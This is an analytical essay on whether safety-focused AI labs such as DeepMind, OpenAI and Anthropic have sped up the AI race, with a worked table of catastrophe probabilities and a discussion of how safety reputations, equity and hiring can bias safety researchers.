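Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, says he worried about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) well before he started the company. People willing to work on the problem were hard to find. DeepMind's first safety hire, in about 2013, agreed to work on safety only part-time, because giving up capabilities research might have hurt his career. In the interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel asked what DeepMind's overall effect had been. "I think we have accelerated capabilities," Legg said, but he thought many of those advances would have happened before long without DeepMind.

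Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn about superintelligence, helped DeepMind get started. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that he played a part in introducing its founders to their first funder. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, describes how he connected them with the investor Peter Thiel. Sam Altman wrote in a 2023 post, reproduced by Smoking Robot (2023), that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, so "more than anyone else" shouldn't be taken literally.

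OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, which had bought DeepMind. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include a May 2015 email in which Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI. If so, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he planned to require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, according to an email OpenAI has published.

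Within months of OpenAI's launch, its founders worried about losing a race. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI needed a significant result within six to nine months. In January, someone had warned him that OpenAI's plan to share its technology openly might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing its research helped with recruitment in the meantime.

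Former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic. Some of them had discovered how predictably models improve with size and had led the training of GPT-3. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic argues that safety researchers need frontier models because some dangers may appear only in near-human-level systems and some safety methods work only on large models. It acknowledges a "difficult trade-off", since its research might speed up dangerous technology. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only after the gap between it and public models had narrowed.

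In the online discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to be near the front in capabilities but not at it, to avoid speeding up the race. That caution didn't last, and by 2026 the company was releasing some of the most capable models in the world.

The usual defence, that others would have built these systems anyway, is partly right. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and Google had the money to develop it. But Alec Radford introduced generative pretraining at OpenAI, a company founded partly out of fear of AI. His work had nothing to do with alignment, so it wouldn't count among safety researchers' own inventions. Someone else would probably have had the same idea, though perhaps months or years later.

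The defence can also be self-fulfilling, because a lab that enters the race on the grounds that others are racing gives the next founder one more competitor to worry about. Musk helped found OpenAI to counter Google, and in 2023 he was building xAI to compete with OpenAI, although Hagy (2023) reported that he and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for affirming in 2026 that he was committed to racing because others would go ahead regardless.

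### How a safer lab can raise total risk

A lab can be much safer than its competitors and still leave the world in more danger. Suppose two labs each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 9.8%. A third lab enters with only a 2% chance. The table shows how the total risk depends on what happens to the first two labs.

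| What happens | Safer lab | Each rival | Number of rivals | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The safer lab never exists | None | 5% | 2 | 9.8% |
| It enters and the rivals hurry | 2% | 6% | 2 | 13.4% |
| It enters and the rivals don't change | 2% | 5% | 2 | 11.6% |
| It enters and the rivals copy its safeguards | 2% | 3.5% | 2 | 8.7% |
| It replaces one rival | 2% | 5% | 1 | 6.9% |

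If the new lab takes a rival's place, total risk falls. If it is an additional competitor, each rival's risk has to fall from 5% to about 4% to offset the risk the new lab adds. A safety grade can show that the new lab is less risky than its rivals, but not what would have happened without the lab.

There is evidence that a release can make rivals hurry. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google rushed to release Bard over the objections of two reviewers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains how such a race could reduce safety. If models improve twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation before a more capable one replaces it, so they make less progress at every level of capability. Competition may also draw people away from safety work.

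There is also evidence that rivals copy safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, although they may have taken the idea from METR. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that a frontier company can help by developing cheap safety measures that others adopt. But some people at Anthropic had previously worked on safety at OpenAI, and some of the same measures might have spread even if Anthropic had never been founded.

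*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains why Joe Carlsmith, who had spent years studying AI risk for a philanthropic organisation, was about to join Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He thought the world would be worse without the company because its useful actions outweighed its contribution to the race, but he was less sure of this than he would have liked. His uncertainty seems right, because nobody can observe the world without Anthropic. The lab probably reduced some risks at its rivals and increased others, and the available evidence doesn't show which effect was larger.

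### What a reputation for safety buys

Carlsmith also worried that people like him would make the public trust Anthropic more than it deserved. Undeserved trust could help a lab raise money, hire people or avoid regulation, so a safety team could make the lab more dangerous even if all its research was excellent.

The evidence is best for hiring. In December 2015, when DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's founding researchers, Altman told Musk that the researchers felt great and were saying that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. OpenAI had offered them $175,000 plus shares in start-ups, while Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI's mission evidently persuaded some people to accept less money. But OpenAI soon raised its founders' salaries to $275,000, more than the $250,000 a year DeepMind had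 offered another of them. OpenAI also had no established safety team, so these people were responding to its mission rather than to the presence of safety researchers.

Concern about safety helped with early fundraising too. Yudkowsky's introduction is one example, and Anthropic's early investors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both major donors to AI safety work. A safety team isn't necessary for raising large sums later, though, since xAI has plenty of money and almost no safety researchers.

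Labs can also advertise safety with weak evidence. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for treating results on part of a bias benchmark, BBQ, as a safety measure. Scores on that part have a correlation of 0.77 with general ability. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by accuracy on BBQ gave results closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests, yet BBQ was often the only bias benchmark that companies reported with new models. This is evidence that labs report doubtful measures, but it does not show that investors or officials believe them.

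There is little direct evidence that a good safety team has persuaded lawmakers to regulate a lab more lightly. California's SB 53 lets labs write the frameworks they must follow, as one might expect if lawmakers trusted them, but it gives xAI the same freedom as Anthropic. The Trump administration took Fable 5 offline even though Anthropic had the best grades in the AI Safety Index. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that enthusiasm about AI's opportunities was driving many political decisions by 2025 and 2026. That enthusiasm could explain light regulation even if safety teams had no influence.

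Some leaders of these labs have asked for more controls on AI development. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic urging its rivals to accept a form of arms control. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, warned of a "race to the bottom" and called for "smart regulation" in a conversation reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). These statements are evidence against the claim that labs use their reputations only to keep regulation away, though not conclusive, because a lab can support regulation in general and still resist a rule that would delay its next model.

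### Pay, equity and loyalty

OpenAI's founders saw the problem with giving researchers a financial interest in what they build. In June 2015 Altman proposed paying them partly in shares of other start-ups, so that their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". He thought this would remove some of the conflict. Musk later objected that the start-up shares confused the incentives.

A safety researcher who owns shares in an AI company can lose money by recommending a delay. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked Carlsmith why someone who might judge whether Claude was safe should accept equity at all. Carlsmith had said he would keep his spending low enough to be comfortable leaving or seeing the shares fall, but he acknowledged some risk of bias remained. In *Anthropic*, Matuschak criticised the company's 2023 statement for not discussing the incentives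 of its founders, funders and employees.

Besides money, colleagues and publishing restrictions can influence safety researchers. Carlsmith expected to be exposed to his colleagues' views, and agreed to get Anthropic's approval before publishing anything specifically about his work there, though he could write freely about other subjects, including AI risk. Hiring may also select for people who can accept the danger. Legg told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about the risks of AGI to see how they reacted. Applicants who found those risks unacceptable presumably took other jobs.

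Researchers' public dissent shows that employers haven't simply bought their silence. Jan Leike and David Robinson criticised OpenAI when they left, and Evan Hubinger, while still leading alignment science at Anthropic, said that AI could well kill everyone. But researchers can be alarmed about future AI without opposing their employer's next release. Hubinger clarified that he considered today's models low risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. He may be right, but Anthropic's commercial interests would also favour that conclusion.

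Outside assessors who own no shares in AI companies could help detect this bias. Before a release, they and the lab's safety staff could judge the same test results separately. If the staff were consistently more lenient, that would be a reason to suspect their incentives, though the difference might instead come from their better understanding of the model.
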